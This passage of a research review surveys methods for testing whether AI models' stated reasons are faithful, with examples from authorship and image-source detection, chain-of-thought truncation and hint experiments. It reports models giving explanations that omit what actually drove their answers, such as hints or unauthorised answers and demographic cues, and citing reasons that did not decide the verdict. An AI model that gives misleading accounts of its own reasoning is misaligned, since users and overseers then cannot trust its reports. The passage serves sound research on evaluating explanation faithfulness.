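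Some of the stated reasons were mistaken but may still have affected the answers, especially since the reasoning came first. GPT-5 wrote that it attributed one text to Claude partly because Claude often uses phrases of the form "not merely X but Y". The text did contain such a phrase, but Gemini had written it, and Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model across all the texts. GPT-5 also dismissed "gpt-5" as a false entry in the list because it believed that no such model existed yet. That belief was wrong, but it would have given GPT-5 a reason never to choose itself.

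In the yes/no task, GPT-5 once explained a "no" by saying that it should not claim authorship without being certain. This explanation is consistent with how rarely it claimed any text, and suggests that the low scores partly measure caution. Bai and colleagues say that companies may have trained their models not to recognise themselves. Researchers have also found internal signals of self-recognition in a smaller model, so a model that doesn't claim a text may still have information about whether it wrote it.

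Models from late 2026 give more specific reasons. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* grouped its detectors' explanations into cues and kept the cues that a detector mentioned significantly more often for one lab's texts than for any other's. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon agreed on what sets each lab apart. In their explanations, Claude's stories return to the same motifs and end quietly, while Gemini's use the same common names for invented people.

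This agreement does not show that the cues decided the verdicts, or even that they were in the texts. After a detector chose "Claude", it could have repeated what people commonly say about Claude's fiction. Those cues would still match the correct lab as long as the detector's verdicts were mostly right.

Texts by Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provide a way to check. In the same study, Opus 5.5 attributed 88 percent of the texts by Kimi K2 to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 93 percent. Both attributed nearly all the texts by the newer Kimi K3 to Claude. The detectors reported far more of Claude's traits in K3's texts than in K2's. If they had merely listed Claude's traits after reaching their verdict, the numbers should have been about the same, so their explanations probably do depend on the text. But they attributed K2's texts to Claude almost as often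 despite reporting far fewer traits, so either a few traits are enough or the detectors also used something they did not mention.

### Reasons for calling an image real or fake

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had people and models judge the source of images using the same format. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and receipts, and added 1,200 synthetic counterparts from six image generators. Each of 136 people judged 20 images, while GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B each judged all 1,400. For every image, the participant or model gave a verdict, a confidence rating and one to three reasons from a list of ten, which included inconsistent lighting, abnormal edges and "Intuitive, hard to explain". The models also had to add a comment in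 their own words, which was optional for people.

About a fifth of the people's comments appealed to intuition, as when someone wrote that an image looked real but felt off, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the models' comments. If the features that separate real from synthetic images are hard to put into words, "hard to explain" will often be the most accurate answer. The models could have given that answer, but they almost always gave one that sounded more specific. The difference could also mean that the models had definite reasons and the people did not.

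The models' explanations often only sounded specific. When GPT-5.1 called an image real, 96 percent of its comments used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible signs of AI, without naming a feature of that image. The figure was 79 percent for Qwen3-VL, 45 percent for each Gemini model and 14 percent for people. GPT-5.1 called all 200 real photographs real, but also about 800 of the synthetic images, so it gave this kind of reason for about four synthetic images for every real photograph.

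The reason "no visible artefacts" is almost useless to someone trying to spot fakes, but it may be faithful. Tan and colleagues concluded that the models answer "real" unless they find strong evidence against it. If a model follows that rule, "no visible artefacts" fairly describes why it accepted an image. GPT-5.1's confidence ratings were more misleading. It was right 65 percent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29 percent of the time when it rated it at 7.

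People also sometimes gave true reasons that didn't help them identify the source. They wrongly rejected 51 percent of the real receipts, often pointing to creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which real receipts have. People did better where everyday knowledge helped. One participant rejected a synthetic picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, saying nobody would serve them together, while all four models accepted it as real with high confidence.

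A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified all the comments, and it may share the blind spots of the models under study. People also commented on only 58 percent of their trials, and their reasons on the remaining trials may have been different.

Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, viewed models' explanations more favourably. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 on 50 photographs of faces and 350 synthetic ones. For ten of the images, they ran each model five times and checked its reasons against the picture. GPT-5.2 was right in 45 of 48 usable cases, citing details such as blurred hair and implausible backgrounds, and GPT-4o was right in 28. They found no invented features in any model's explanations, even when the verdict was wrong.

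Salamon and colleagues infer too much when they take this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning, although they acknowledge that the models' internal logic remains inaccessible. One person audited only ten images, and a visible flaw can be real without having influenced the verdict. The wrong verdicts make this clear, because if a model can find a reasonable-looking irregularity in a genuine photograph, finding one in a synthetic image does little to explain how it tells the two apart.

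A separate experiment in the same study used altered images. Pictures from Gemini's website carry a small sparkle-shaped logo, and Gemini detected all of the ones it was given. It detected 90 percent after the researchers cropped out the logo, so the logo had affected some of its verdicts. Gemini could still detect images without the logo, and it again detected every one when the researchers both cropped the logo and used another image model to disrupt an invisible watermark. The researchers acknowledge that disrupting the watermark this way may have added new flaws to the images.

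*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that models identify synthetic images by their visible flaws. Annotators outlined about 18,000 flaws in synthetic images, from odd textures to violations of physics. Specialised detectors, which give only a verdict, were not consistently better at catching images with visible flaws than images without them. Even detectors that the researchers trained to locate the flaws relied largely on other features to decide whether an image was fake.

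Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and four open models which kinds of flaw each synthetic image contained. They scored the answers by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed flaws and false reports. GPT-4o scored 92 for malformed text and symbols, where random answers would score 31. It scored 9 for unnatural textures, where random answers would score 30, and zero for colour. GPT-4o's reports of garbled lettering are therefore much more credible than its failure to mention texture flaws. The result is compatible with Salamon and colleagues' audit, because a model can overlook most flaws and still correctly describe the few it mentions.

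### What the explanations do for readers

People who consult a model about authorship usually cannot check its reasons by eye. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust the model. They asked 95 people to identify authors with the help of an AI system. A pipeline built on a language model generated two kinds of explanation, one listing features of style and the other rewriting passages to illustrate a style.

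Neither kind of explanation made the participants more accurate overall, but the rewritten examples helped them rely on the system more appropriately. Seeing both kinds together made people more inclined to follow the AI when they should not have and less inclined to use their own judgement, without making them better at the task. Plausible reasons can therefore lead people to trust a system too much, whether or not those reasons are faithful.

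### The limits of reading the reasons

Reading a model's reasons can show that some are false, such as the claim that the RNA passage lacked technical depth, and that others don't help identify the source. GPT-5 cited the phrase "not merely" when it answered "Claude", but the phrase was more common in Gemini's texts. The phrase may still have been what led GPT-5 to that answer.

Reading a model's rationale cannot show which reasons the model used. GPT-5.1 gave its stock comment almost every time it called an image real, but the response format put the verdict before the comment. The model may therefore have reached the verdict in some other way and then added the comment.

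## Tests that remove or mask features of the input

To find out which stated reasons affected a verdict, a tester can run a perturbation test on the rationale, in five steps:

1. The tester records the model's verdict on a passage and the probability the model gives it.
2. The tester lists the features that the rationale cites and marks the words that carry them.
3. In a copy of the passage, the tester deletes those words or masks them with a neutral marker, then asks for a verdict in a fresh conversation.
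4. In further copies, the tester removes the same number of other words, chosen at random.
5. The tester compares the drops in probability.

The random removals are a control. Almost any damage to a passage can lower a model's confidence, so a drop in confidence after removing the cited words means little unless the tester compares it with the effect of removing other words.

### Measuring the drop

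DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tasks for models that highlight the words supporting their answers, defined two measures that researchers still use:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Here *x* is the passage, *r* is the cited part, and *m* is the probability that the model gives to its original verdict. If the cited words were the basis of the verdict, comprehensiveness should be high, because the model loses confidence without them. Sufficiency should be low, because the cited words alone should support nearly the same confidence. (The name is confusing, since a low score means that the words do suffice.)

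Suppose a detector labels a 200-word passage "machine" and cites transitions that make up 12 of its words. The tester might get these results:

| Input | Probability of "machine" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.90 | – |
| Without the 12 cited words | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Without 12 random words | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Only the 12 cited words | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Only 12 random words | 0.52 | 0.38 |

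Removing the cited words lowers the detector's probability of "machine" by 0.28 (comprehensiveness), about 0.22 more than removing any 12 words would. Keeping only the cited words lowers it by 0.20 (sufficiency), much less than the 0.38 for keeping only random words. The transitions apparently mattered, but they were not the whole basis, because the detector still leans towards "machine" without them.

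DeYoung and colleagues also removed random words, and their results show why this comparison is needed. They tested several ways of picking out the words that mattered to a classifier. On a set of commonsense questions, removing the words with the highest attention weights (a measure of how heavily the network draws on each word) caused an average drop of 0.080, compared with 0.072 for random words. On film reviews, the high-attention words were the most plausible selection, since they agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence. However, they were less faithful than the words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates importance from the model's answers to many partly masked copies. Removing the high-attention words caused a drop of 0.129, compared with 0.187 for LIME's words and 0.058 for random words.

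When the model is very confident, a large effect may barely change the probability of its verdict. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99, for example, cuts the odds in favour of the verdict about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1. Testers can avoid missing such effects by comparing odds. If a commercial chatbot returns only a verdict, the tester has to run each version many times and count the verdicts. With 100 runs of each version, a fall from 90 to 80 percent has a standard error of 5 points, so testers need many runs or many passages to detect modest effects.

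### What identifies a novelist

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, ran removal experiments on authorship. They took three novels by each of 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937, and cut them into single sentences of 20 to 50 words. They trained models on sentences from two of each author's novels and withheld the third, so that a model that had learned only the characters and setting of a particular book would fail on the withheld one.

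The best models, Meta's Llama-3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, both named the right author for more than half of all the test sentences. On the withheld novels they were right roughly 24 percent of the time, about 6.5 times the rate expected by chance, so they had learned something about authors as well as books.

The models could also have remembered the novels from their original training, so Hicke and Mimno asked both models for the author of each excerpt before any tuning. Llama-3 named the right author for 33 percent of the excerpts, and Flan-T5 XL did so for only one excerpt in the test set. Llama-3 did better on more famous authors, as measured by the length of their Wikipedia pages, and reached 88 percent for Dickens. After tuning, it identified only 44 percent of the Dickens excerpts, or 134, and the untuned model had already identified 133 of those. The tuned Llama-3 probably recognised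 much of Dickens from memory, so removing features from his sentences would partly test how well it could still recognise an altered quotation.

This check assumes that an untuned model cannot recognize each author's style and can name an author only by recalling the text. That assumption was reasonable for these two models, but it would fail for the models of late 2026, which can identify who wrote unpublished texts.

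Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences without retraining the models. They removed capital letters or punctuation, masked proper nouns, masked function words (common words such as "the", "with" and "her") and shuffled the word order. They judged the effects on the withheld novels only:

- Removing capitals or punctuation slightly lowered accuracy at naming authors. It made almost no difference, or even helped, when models trained in the same way had to name a novel's genre.
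- Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by 9 percent on average for Llama-3 and 4 percent for Flan-T5 XL across the two tasks.
- Masking function words and shuffling the word order did the most damage. With shuffled words, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple classifier that ignores word order altogether.

The result for function words seemed to confirm earlier work on authorship. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace used such words to separate Hamilton's *Federalist Papers* from Madison's, and many later studies have treated them as the main carriers of an author's style. But function words are also very common. Masking them all removes 11 of the 24 words in one of the sample sentences, from *Oliver Twist*.

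Hicke and Mimno therefore masked as many random words in each sentence as there were function words. Accuracy fell further than it had with function words masked, by about 8 percent for Llama-3 and 0.5 percent for Flan-T5 XL. The difference for Flan-T5 XL is too small to mean much with about 2,700 withheld sentences and a single run. Still, neither model depended on function words more than on other words. The random words could include function words, so the comparison probably understates how much the rarer words mattered. When they masked one class of function word at a time, the number of masked words closely predicted the loss of accuracy at naming authors, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

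Without the control, anyone checking a rationale that cited an author's "characteristic use of small words" would have seen a large drop and accepted the rationale.

Hicke and Mimno also studied the inner workings of Flan-T5 XL, first by computing Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output over all the orders in which one could add the words to the input. In practice, researchers approximate it because there are too many orders to try. The results were hard to interpret, since neither of the two rankings they produced described a style. When they ranked words by average value, the top of the list was mostly names and other rare words, such as "Poirot" and "Deronda", because an average favours words that are decisive in the few sentences where they occur. When they ranked words by total value, the top words were "the", "of", "and" and "to", which scored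 highly because they occur everywhere.

Two methods can appear to conflict when they are applied to different sentences. Characters' names ranked high by average Shapley value, yet masking them did little harm. Hicke and Mimno computed the Shapley values on all the test sentences, including those from novels used in training, where a character's name gives the author away. They measured the effect of masking on the withheld novels, where most of the names are new.

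Two further analyses gave clearer hints. In the first, pronouns stood out in the attention weights more than any other type of function word, with "her" and "she" most distinctive of female authors and "we", "us" and "our" of male ones. Attention is a doubtful guide to how much a word influences the output, as the film reviews showed, but masking pronouns also reduced Flan-T5 XL's performance more than masking any other class. The second analysis compared the model's internal representations of each word in different authors' sentences. Flan-T5 XL was better at identifying authors who used words in unusual ways (a correlation of 0.57) and authors whose test sentences used words much as their training sentences did (0.66). This suggests that the model responded to how an author uses words as well as to which words appear.

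None of these experiments scored a rationale, since Hicke and Mimno trained the models to output only a name. They were studying literary style rather than self-reports. Their results are averages over 27 authors, so a feature with a small overall effect could still be decisive for one author.

### Importance scores on detectors of machine text

A tester can also have software score every word and compare the high-scoring words with the rationale, instead of choosing features to remove. This only helps if the scores are themselves faithful. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested three scoring methods on detectors of ChatGPT's writing: LIME; SHAP, which estimates each word's Shapley value or a close variant; and Anchor, which looks for a rule, such as "if the text contains this word, the detector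 will usually answer 'machine'".

Researchers in one study used 305 short texts and three detectors of machine-generated text, with accuracies of 99, 92 and 74 percent. In one test, they combined random sentences by people and by ChatGPT, and checked whether the word scored highest in the explanation came from the source the detector had predicted. In another, they masked the ten highest-scoring words and counted how many correct verdicts changed. They also tested simulatability by asking 36 people with a computing background to predict a detector's verdicts before and after seeing explanations.

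| Method | Top word from the named source | Correct verdicts lost after masking ten words | People's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 69% | 50% | 76% → 78% |
| Anchor | 59% | 28% | 69% → 70% |
| LIME | 55% | 47% | 74% → 64% |
| Random scores | 57% | 51% | – |

Schoenegger and colleagues recommend SHAP, which also gave the most stable scores. But masking ten random words changed as many of the detectors' verdicts as masking the ten that SHAP ranked highest. The texts had only 50 to 150 words, so removing any ten may have disrupted the detectors so much that the choice of words hardly mattered. A masking test that doesn't separate SHAP's choices from random ones is a poor way to judge a rationale. Participants rated LIME's explanations the most useful, although LIME was the only method that made their predictions significantly worse.

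More recent work scores measured properties of a text instead of its words. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained detectors on 30 properties, such as vocabulary size and the rate of repeated word pairs. Rationales use similar terms, so a score for repetition bears directly on the claim that a text is repetitive. The detectors did well on the collections they were trained on, but their accuracy fell on other collections and other generators, and SHAP ranked different properties highest for different collections. A property that drives one detector's verdicts on one collection is therefore weak evidence about what drives another detector's verdicts, and even weaker evidence about what drives a chatbot's.

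Other recent results suggest caution about SHAP. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of steering those features. The correlation for the size of the effects was only 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did not reliably predict their direction.

Despite this, some systems treat SHAP scores as ground truth. In *NotAI.AI* (2026), a language model receives a detector's verdict and its strongest SHAP scores and writes an explanation for the reader. Two other models checked 500 of these explanations against the scores and found few errors. This check shows that the language model reported the scores correctly, but if the scores misdescribe the detector, the explanation will too.

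### Testing the reasons a model gives

Removal tests can also let the model choose which words to remove. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) has models either list the words that mattered to a prediction or erase those words themselves. The researchers then give the model its redacted sentence and check whether the prediction changes. This test also needs the random control, because a model that erases nearly everything will usually change its prediction.

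Free-form rationales are harder to test this way, since the tester must decide which words carry a feature such as "repetitive transitions". The prompt in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* makes this easier by requiring the detector to support every observation with an exact quotation, rate its strength as low, medium or high, and name the decisive factors. If the ratings are faithful, removing the "high" quotations should affect the verdict more than removing the same amount of "low" ones. Such a test would be worthwhile because detectors largely cited the same evidence for a text but agreed less on which piece had decided the verdict.

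In the same study, 9.5 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. To test whether dates affected the verdicts, the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on who wrote the prose and at most four on who had the ideas. As many changed when the researchers reran the original prompt. The new dates did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, which changed 29 of its verdicts on ideas to "AI" and one to "human".

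Opus 5.5 therefore probably cites dates that did not decide its verdict. This helps explain why, on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 80 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of the time when it used the argument from dates. Since changing the dates hardly affects its verdicts, it is more likely that Opus 5.5 was already likely to answer "human" and cited the date as support than that the date misled it. Comparing the documents where it cited a date with those where it did not would be a stronger test, because an average over all 190 could hide a few verdicts that did depend on the date.

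### Removing the reasoning instead

When a model reasons before it answers, a tester can leave the passage alone and alter the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once. On algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.
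- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The tasks came out in nearly the same order.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the model merely benefited from more computation. The dots did not improve accuracy.
- They reworded the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. If so, a strong detector that recognises a machine-written text immediately may write reasoning that doesn't affect its verdict. However, asking for observations does affect some verdicts on source. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at recognising human ideas in machine-written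 prose by more than 10 points.

Tests that alter the written reasoning show whether the answer depends on it, but not whether the reasons are true of the passage or influenced the model's first impression of it. For example, a detector might respond to the frequency of certain short words, write "the transitions are repetitive", and then answer "machine" because of that sentence. The reasoning would pass a test that deletes the sentence, because the verdict would change. Deleting the transitions from the passage instead would expose the false reason, because the short words would still prompt the same sentence and the same verdict.

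Conversely, a model may settle on "machine" because of the transitions and accurately report this in reasoning that no longer affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a stricter test, which replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This test would count the accurate report as unfaithful. Only tests on the input apply to explanations that come after the verdict, such as those Yuan and colleagues collected.

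### Damaged text

Removing words from a passage leaves unnatural text, and a detector of machine writing may react to the damage itself. Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words with random ones made texts look more human to their detectors, probably because the texts became less coherent. Such damage would exaggerate the importance of reasons for the verdict "machine" and hide the importance of reasons for "human". Testers should therefore report results for the two verdicts separately.

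A random control corrects for damage to the text only if it does as much damage as the test. Deleting "This is why" from the start of a sentence leaves it grammatical, but deleting three random words usually does not. The control would then do more damage than the test, and the transitions would seem less important than they are. Testers can match the control more closely by deleting other phrases of the same length that the grammar doesn't require. But the closer the match, the more likely it is that the control phrases also helped produce the verdict.

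Masking words with a marker preserves the length of the text, but the marker is unfamiliar to the model. Schoenegger and colleagues compared several ways of removing and replacing words and found none that worked equally well for every detector. Another remedy is to retrain the model on texts with gaps, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. But this produces a different model, which may learn to use features that the original ignored. Outsiders also cannot retrain a commercial chatbot. Rewriting the passage so that it still reads naturally avoids the gaps, but the new wording can introduce other cues.

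### Features that cover for one another

Suppose a detector gives "machine" a probability of 0.9 when a passage has repetitive transitions, long sentences or both, and 0.5 when it has neither. If a passage has both, removing either one leaves the probability at 0.9, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. A tester who removed only one feature at a time would wrongly reject both as reasons for the detector's output.

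Shapley values partly solve this. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.2. But a detector in which each feature independently adds 0.2 would produce the same scores. Keeping one feature at a time distinguishes the two detectors, since the probability is 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The tester therefore needs to try combinations, and their number doubles with every feature, so twenty features have more than a million.

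The rationale may also omit the feature that compensates for a cited one, so the tester will not know to remove it. A drop of zero then shows that the verdict did not need the cited features, but they may still have contributed. The result for dates has this weakness, because other signs of a text's age could have made up for the missing years. A large drop can also mislead, since deleting transitions shortens sentences and changes the share of common words, and the detector may have responded to one of those changes.

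### Features that nobody can delete

Many rationales cite features that can't be located in particular words, such as rhythm, tone or an even structure. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys its rhythm, but also its grammar and most of its meaning. The large effect that Hicke and Mimno found for word order could come from any of these losses. Testers can be more selective by reordering whole sentences, which disturbs the structure of a passage but leaves each sentence intact, or by splitting long sentences, which changes the rhythm but keeps nearly all the words. Both edits still change several properties at once.

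Detectors also often cite the absence of something, such as spelling mistakes, personal details or, for GPT-5.1, visible signs of AI in an image. Deletion cannot test these reasons. To find out whether the absence of mistakes contributed to a verdict of "machine", the tester has to add mistakes.

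## Tests that change one feature and compare the answers

A counterfactual test, such as adding spelling mistakes to a clean passage, can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the edit:

| | Rationale mentions the change | Rationale omits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Consistent with faithfulness | Evidence of unfaithfulness |
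| Verdict stays the same | Unclear | Consistent with faithfulness |

The lower left cell is unclear because a feature can make a model more confident without changing its verdict. Researchers have proposed several scoring rules, which differ mainly in which of these cells they count.

### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word or short phrase into the input and look for insertions that change the model's answer. When an insertion does this and the new explanation contains none of the inserted words, they class the explanation as unfaithful.

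In one task, a model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. One premise described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model correctly answered "neither". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit was black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which ignores the colour.

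Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of a small language model on three tasks, trying up to 32 insertions for each input. For the worst version on each task, 37, 52 and 59 percent of inputs had at least one insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation. An input counts if even one of its insertions produces such a failure, and more attempts would probably find more failures, so these figures don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

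The inserted word may also have affected the answer only indirectly, by leading the model to rely on another part of the input, which the explanation then described correctly. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to be rare. They argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, since adding it changed the answer.

The test also reveals little about models whose answers rarely change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts it for models that answer questions about images, and counts every unchanged answer as a pass. If 2 edits in 100 change the answer and the model mentions neither, it scores 0.98 out of 1. The study therefore also reports the share of answer-changing edits that models mention, which is zero in this example.

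### Measuring the size of the effect

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out two faults in the insertion test. A model can pass it by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since that always includes the inserted word. The test also doesn't measure how much the probability of each answer changed. A rise from 49 to 51 percent can change the model's answer and count as an effect, while a rise from 1 to 49 percent does not.

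Their correlational test asks whether explanations mention an insertion more often when it has a larger effect. They measure the effect by the total shift in the answer probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) before − *P*(*y*) after|

The sum covers every possible answer *y*. When there are only two answers, the shift is simply the change in the probability of either one. The score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the insertion:

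score = [(mean shift if mentioned − mean shift if not) / standard deviation of shifts] × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

Suppose a tester inserts a word into five passages and records how likely a detector thinks it is that a machine wrote each one:

| Passage | Before | After | Shift | Verdict changes | Word mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | no | yes |
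| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | no | no |
| D | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| E | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 | no | yes |

The mean shift is 0.31 for the three mentioned words and 0.16 for the other two. The standard deviation of all five shifts is 0.194, and the square root of 3/5 × 2/5 is 0.490. The score is therefore (0.15 / 0.194) × 0.490, or 0.38.

The insertion test would count only passage D as a failure, where the word barely mattered. It would miss passage C, where an unmentioned word raised the probability by 0.30. The correlational test penalises the omission in C but not the one in D. If the detector had mentioned only the words in A, B and C, it would have scored 0.95, the highest score possible with these shifts. If it had copied out every passage in full, it would have received no credit, because mentions would no longer vary with the shift.

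Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs of Meta's Llama 2 models, and the two tests ranked the tasks differently. On commonsense questions, the largest model's explanations omitted the inserted word in only 24 percent of the cases where its answer changed, its best result on any task. But its correlational score was 0.08, probably because its long explanations repeated much of the question, including words that had no effect. When the model judged premises and hypotheses, its explanations omitted the word slightly more often, in 29 percent of such cases, but its correlational score was 0.41.

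The same group's *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a simpler version that correlates mentions with whether the answer changed at all. This version needs no probabilities, so testers can use it on commercial chatbots. The group found that it accounts for most of the variation in the original scores. But the two versions can disagree when there are only a few items. The five passages above score −0.17 on the simpler version because it counts the large shifts in B and C as no effect.

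### Changing a concept

Rationales usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's experience or a passage's tone, rather than single words, so *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes whole concepts. In one example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

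To automate such tests, Matton and colleagues have a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and suggest other values for them. GPT-4o then rewrites the question, either replacing one concept's value or removing the information, and keeps everything else the same. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers compare two numbers for each concept:

causal effect = average of *D*(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

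stated importance = share of explanations implying that the concept influenced the answer

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. A change from a 70/30 split to an even one gives about 0.09. The faithfulness score is the correlation between causal effect and stated importance across a question's concepts. Because each question has only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions.

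Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The 90 percent credible intervals are in brackets:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

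The intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The individual questions are more informative. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The actions were just as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the original answer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught GPT-4o to avoid judging people by social group, a reason its explanations did not mention.

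The explanations could also emphasise minor causes. In a medical question about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most (0.32), but Claude never cited it. It cited her vital signs every time, although their effect was only 0.07.

The method relies on GPT-4o to make the edits and interpret the explanations, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If a question implies a person's gender in two ways, changing one of them may have no effect on the answer.

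### Hints that change the answer

A tester can also add a hint to the prompt. In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) do this to study what they call epistemic faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the evidence the model relied on. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint that points to an answer. If the model switches to that answer, they ask for its reasons. Another model judges whether the explanation acknowledges relying on the hint.

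They collected 1,000 changed answers for each type of hint from two small open models, and 50 from each of two commercial models. The table shows the percentage of explanations that acknowledged the hint:

| Type of hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion, such as a professor's | 36 | 66 | 54 | 68 |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 9 | 14 | 26 | 54 |
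| Answer hidden in code | 3 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Answer hidden in markup | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The models acknowledged other people's opinions much more often than answers hidden in code or markup. Asking Llama specifically about external hints raised its acknowledgment rate to 59 percent for opinions but only 7 percent for markup. Llama also credited opinions attributed to a Stanford professor more often (21 percent of cases) than those attributed to a taxi driver (2 percent).

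Alon and colleagues then tried to make the explanations more faithful without retraining the models. They estimated how much each word of the prompt had contributed to the answer and increased the model's attention to the most important words while it generated its explanation. After this change, Llama's explanations acknowledged opinions in 48 percent of cases and hidden markup in 10 percent. But the study included only cases where the hint had changed the answer, so it cannot show whether the adjusted models' explanations would also cite hints that had no effect. Siegel and colleagues found the same weakness in the insertion test.

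### Supplying the missing fact

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) used the model's own explanation to choose what to change. Small open models read short profiles of four or six candidate answers to a question and chose one. They also named a candidate they had ruled out and a fact missing from its profile. Rastogi then added that fact to the profile and asked the question again in a fresh conversation.

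In one item, a model rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. The added sentence was false, but the model's stated objection was only that the information was missing.

A model might switch merely because the profile had changed, so Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the example, the sentence was about a Chilean football season, and the model kept its original choice. He also added each sentence to the profile of a candidate that the model had not mentioned. When he asked again without changing anything, the models always repeated their original choice.

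He ran the experiment three times, with 387, 314 and 563 items. Each cell below compares two edits. The first number is how many items had only the first edit make the model choose the edited candidate, and the second is how many had only the second edit do so. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
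| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 : 7* | 10 : 6 | 32 : 15 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 : 6 | 13 : 4 | 22 : 5* |
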